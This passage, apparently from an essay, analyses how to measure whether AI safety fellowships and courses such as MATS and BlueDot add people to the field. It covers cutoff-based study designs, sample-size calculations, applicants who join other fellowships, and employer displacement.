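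The scores may be less useful than the proposal assumes. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* describes selection for summer 2026. Of 2,203 applicants, 1,991 passed an initial screening and 804 reached the final stage, mostly based on a composite score. Mentors invited 519 to a test or interview and ranked 189. MATS made offers to 126 of these and waitlisted the other 63.

The composite score has a fairly clear cutoff, although MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes three ways around it. But mentors still had to choose among the applicants who cleared it, and they almost never ranked those with the lowest scores. The share of applicants who become fellows therefore barely jumps at the cutoff, and dividing by such a small jump would give a meaningless estimate.

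The cutoffs that determine who gets an offer are in the mentors' own ranked lists. Researchers could treat each list as a separate competition, as Bol and colleagues did with Dutch grants, and compare the lowest-ranked applicants who got offers with the highest-ranked applicants who didn't. In earlier rounds each research stream reviewed its own applicants, so studying those rounds would require the streams to have kept their lists.

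Applicants just above and just below the admissions cutoff are probably much alike. In three earlier rounds, MATS found that applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. Those figures understate how informative applications are, because nobody rated the people MATS had turned away. Thomas-Walters also cites a senior researcher's assessments of 60 junior researchers. The two who turned out strongest had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

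### How many people it would take

Suppose half of near-miss applicants work in AI safety after 18 months, and a fellowship raises this to 65%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and no more than a 5% chance of finding one that does not exist. The number of people needed in each group is then roughly:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 167

A slightly more exact formula gives 170 people per group, or 340 in total. That is enough if the groups differ only by chance, as in a lottery. In a cutoff comparison, the people with places also have higher scores, so separating the effect of the place from that of the score takes a larger sample. *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations* (2008) concludes that cutoff designs typically need three to four times as many people as experiments. For a cutoff in the middle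 of the scores, it gives a multiplier of 2.75 if scores follow a bell curve and 4 if they are evenly spread.

Even that may be optimistic. *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education* (Deke and Dragoset, 2012) used data from four studies and found that a cutoff design needed 9 to 17 times the sample of an experiment, mainly because it has to leave out people whose scores fall outside a chosen band around the cutoff.

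The next table shows how many rounds each fellowship would need to run. MATS has about 120 places. Pivotal, another research fellowship, had 38 in 2025, according to *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?*. Thomas-Walters gives 30 places for ARENA, which teaches technical skills, and 12 to 16 for LASR Labs.

| Fellowship | Places | Rounds for a simple comparison | Rounds with four times the sample | Rounds with nine times the sample |
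|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 120 | 2 | 6 | 13 |
| Pivotal | 38 | 5 | 18 | 41 |
| ARENA | 30 | 6 | 23 | 51 |
| LASR Labs | 16 | 11 | 43 | 96 |

These numbers are optimistic because they assume that every fellow was close to the cutoff and that just as many applicants narrowly missed it. MATS had only 63 people on its waiting list. Comparing them with the 126 who received offers would detect a 15-point effect only about half the time, even if the two groups were otherwise identical. Combining two rounds would raise the chance to 80%.

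Only MATS could plausibly do this alone, so the others would have to pool their data. If a third of the 2,000 to 2,500 people expected to complete research programmes in 2026 had been close to a cutoff, one year's fellows from the whole field would be about enough for a sample four times as large as the simple one, but not nine times as large. A pooled study would also give only an average across very different programmes. Before looking up any careers, researchers could check whether the study was worth doing by running the actual scores through the software described in *Power calculations for regression-discontinuity designs*.

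Short courses would be much harder to test. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, BlueDot Impact has reached over 7,000 people, and almost 1,000 of them now work full-time in AI safety. 80,000 Hours supposes that the courses might deserve credit for about 100 of those careers, which would be an effect of 1.4 percentage points across all 7,000 people. Detecting an effect that small would take about 9,000 people in each group, more than BlueDot has ever taught. The courses could still be excellent value, so a study that found no effect would be a poor reason to close them.

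### Near-miss applicants who join another fellowship

Many people whom one fellowship rejects will get into another, or into the same one later. In the summer 2026 round of MATS, mentors ranked 188 applicants whose application history was known, and 86 of them had applied before. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* describes a progression of fellowships from introductory to advanced, and recommends that rejection letters give promising people a clear path forward. Żurek suggests that people who nearly got into one programme could go straight to the second round of another. These are sensible ways to help applicants, but they make the comparison group more like the fellows.

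If a fellowship raises employment in the field by 15 percentage points, but 40% of near-miss applicants join another fellowship that works equally well, the gap between accepted and near-miss applicants falls to 9 points. Detecting that smaller gap requires a sample nearly three times as large.

| Near-miss applicants who join a similar fellowship | Remaining gap | People per group, simple comparison | People per group, four times the sample |
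|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 points | 170 | 680 |
| 20% | 12 points | 260 | 1,040 |
| 40% | 9 points | 460 | 1,840 |
| 60% | 6 points | 1,030 | 4,120 |

Researchers could divide the 9-point gap by the 60-point difference in the share who attended any fellowship, which again gives 15 points. This assumes that the other fellowships are equally effective, and the estimate is still less precise.

The 9-point figure is still useful to a funder who wants to know what a place at one fellowship adds while the others keep running. But it may be too low for the field as a whole. If MATS accepts one more person who would otherwise have gone to Pivotal, Pivotal can offer their place to someone else. After several such moves, a place may eventually go to an applicant who would otherwise have had no fellowship. That person could be far below the MATS cutoff, in which case a study of MATS applicants near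 the cutoff would miss the effect on their career.

### Objections from people who run fellowships

A cutoff comparison measures the effect on marginal applicants. Someone who works with ML4Good has objected that ML4Good's courses exist mainly for the best three of about 15 participants, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to have found a job in AI safety without a fellowship. That is plausible and fits the Teach For America offer-letter experiment, in which the extra sentence mainly affected people who were less likely to accept.

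But a small effect on very productive people can be worth a lot. Suppose three outstanding participants would each contribute as much as 20 ordinary researchers, and the course raises their chance of entering the field by 5 percentage points. That is worth as much as raising the chance of the other 12 by 25 points (3 × 20 × 0.05 = 12 × 0.25 = 3). The cutoff comparison would capture only the effect on people like the 12. But if selectors are as bad at identifying outstanding applicants as the senior researcher's ratings suggest, some of those applicants will be close to the cutoff.

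Kidd objects to randomising places at MATS because mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and the best mentors want to work only with the strongest candidates. The proposed study avoids this problem because it uses decisions that mentors have already made. MATS might also be able to run a limited lottery by tossing a coin whenever a mentor could not choose between two people for the last place. With 63 people on the waiting list, this could produce at most 63 pairs a round, so it would take at least three rounds to reach 170 people in each group.

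ML4Good, by contrast, sometimes admits everyone who meets a fixed standard and still has empty places. In those cases, a lottery would turn away people the programme had room to teach. Researchers could still test its effect by comparing applicants just above and just below the standard.

If the aim is speed, as Kidd says it is at MATS, researchers can record when each person starts their first full-time role in the field. In this invented example, a fellowship helps people start sooner but adds nobody in the end:

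| Months after the decision | Fellows in the field, of 100 | Near-miss applicants in the field, of 100 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 12 | 55 | 35 | 20 |
| 18 | 65 | 50 | 15 |
| 24 | 68 | 60 | 8 |
| 30 | 70 | 67 | 3 |
| 36 | 70 | 70 | 0 |

If each gap lasts six months, the 100 fellows together gain 33 years of work, or about four months each. A study that checked careers only at month 18 would count 15 additional entrants, even though all 15 would have entered later anyway. The proposed study should therefore check careers at least once more, perhaps after three years.

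Kidd also worries about waiting for results, because the most important achievements of MATS fellows usually come 6 to 18 months after the programme and he expects AI to match human abilities within a few years. Studying past applicants removes most of the wait. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 4,812 completed applications in the four rounds before summer 2026. However, the results would describe an earlier and smaller field.

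Fellowships also help employers judge candidates. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that organisations trusted direct experience of working with someone, or a reference from a researcher they knew, more than credentials, interviews or publications. Some wanted four-week work trials purely for hiring, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates. Researchers could estimate the value of this service by asking employers what they would otherwise have spent to find the same person.

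However, that value should not count as extra people entering the field, because a mentor's reference may only help a fellow get a job over an equally able applicant who narrowly missed a place on the fellowship.

New organisations are a stronger reason to measure more than placements, because they create posts. Researchers could count the organisations that fellows and near-miss applicants start, and the jobs in them. But founders are rare, so detecting a rise from 5% to 10% in the share of people who start an organisation would take about 430 people in each group in a simple comparison. Comparing applicants just above and below a selection cutoff might take more than four times as many. A few large organisations would also account for most of the jobs counted.

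### Asking employers who else they would have hired

Even a perfect study of applicants would not measure displacement. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they fill a post, who else was on the final shortlist and what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied. They might have hired the runner-up, advertised again or left the post empty.

Suppose employers describe 40 hires of former fellows. In 24 cases (60%), they had an equally good second choice. In ten they would have hired someone clearly worse, and in six they would have hired nobody. If the fellowship brought 15 of every 100 fellows into the field, its net addition would be 15 × (1 − 0.60), or six people per 100 fellows, because equally good candidates would have filled the other nine posts.

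A manager who has worked with the new recruit for a year may find it hard to remember how good the runner-up looked, so employers could rate everyone on the shortlist before making an offer. They could also record what they do when their first choice turns them down, which would show the real alternative rather than an imagined one. Following the runners-up would show whether they found other jobs in the field or left it.

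The evidence on whether recruits displace other candidates for jobs is mixed. 80,000 Hours notes that some jobs attract hundreds of applicants, but argues that only a small fraction have the skills employers want. It says these applicants tend to get several offers, and that the best candidate is often much better than the next. If so, the strongest recruits cause little displacement. However, people with several offers are also the most likely to have entered the field without a fellowship.

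There seem to be too few people to supervise junior researchers. The organisations that MATS interviewed lacked senior researchers to train newcomers, so they looked for people who could work independently almost immediately. Some could not hire even when they had funding. The organisations also expected to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years as AI took over more of the work. An extra junior researcher is therefore likely to compete for a limited number of posts, while an extra senior researcher could allow an organisation to take on several juniors.

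Fellowships may more easily increase the number of people in AI safety roles outside research. 80,000 Hours reports that Kairos and Constellation, which both run programmes for newcomers, estimated that fellowships would train about 2,000 researchers in 2026 but only about 300 people for other roles. A job helping to run one policy fellowship attracted only a few qualified candidates, although the fellowship itself received thousands of applications.

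### Which earlier findings are likely to apply

No published study has tested the earlier findings in AI safety, so applying them to its fellowships is inference.

Programmes add fewer people to a profession when their applicants are already committed to it, and this is the finding most likely to apply to AI safety fellowships. Applicants to MATS have usually chosen AI safety before they apply. Rubicon applicants had likewise already chosen research, and the fellowship had no visible effect on whether they stayed in academia. Courses for students or professionals who have not yet considered AI safety may bring in a larger share of people who would not otherwise have entered the field, as the tutoring fellowship did among students outside education.

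Fellowships could have a large effect if employers rely on references from researchers they know, because a fellowship may be one of the few ways for an outsider to get such a reference. Rejected Rubicon applicants could get references from their PhD supervisors and apply to universities around the world. A rejected MATS applicant may have fewer alternatives, although the growing number of fellowships makes this less likely.

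Teach For America's additional share of 43% is a poor guide to AI safety fellowships, because schools and non-profit organisations could absorb many of its recruits. The Army also had plenty of posts to fill, and the NIH's trainees faced less competition for posts than AI safety fellows do. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people are finishing AI safety research programmes in 2026, whereas just over 1,000 people worked full-time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2025, according to 80,000 Hours. Some people complete more than one programme, and the field is growing fast, but it would still have to expand enormously to employ most of those finishing.

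It is less clear whether the findings on money apply. The Army's experience suggests that a higher stipend at one fellowship could draw applicants from others without adding many people to the field. The transition-money experiment suggests that a small grant could matter a lot to someone without savings, even if it is a windfall for most fellows. Fellowships could test this by randomly varying help with moving costs, which would not affect whom mentors choose. The effect of rejection is also unknown. Applicants who can try again elsewhere may be less discouraged than those with one chance, but several rejections could make them give up.

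Results from a small fellowship may not hold for a larger one, as the NIH programme suggests, and the shortage of mentors makes this more likely. A fellow who takes up a mentor's time may displace another fellow or take the mentor away from research. If a cutoff study found that 20 of the last 100 fellows would not otherwise have entered the field, the next 100 places would add fewer new entrants unless the fellowship also found enough good mentors.
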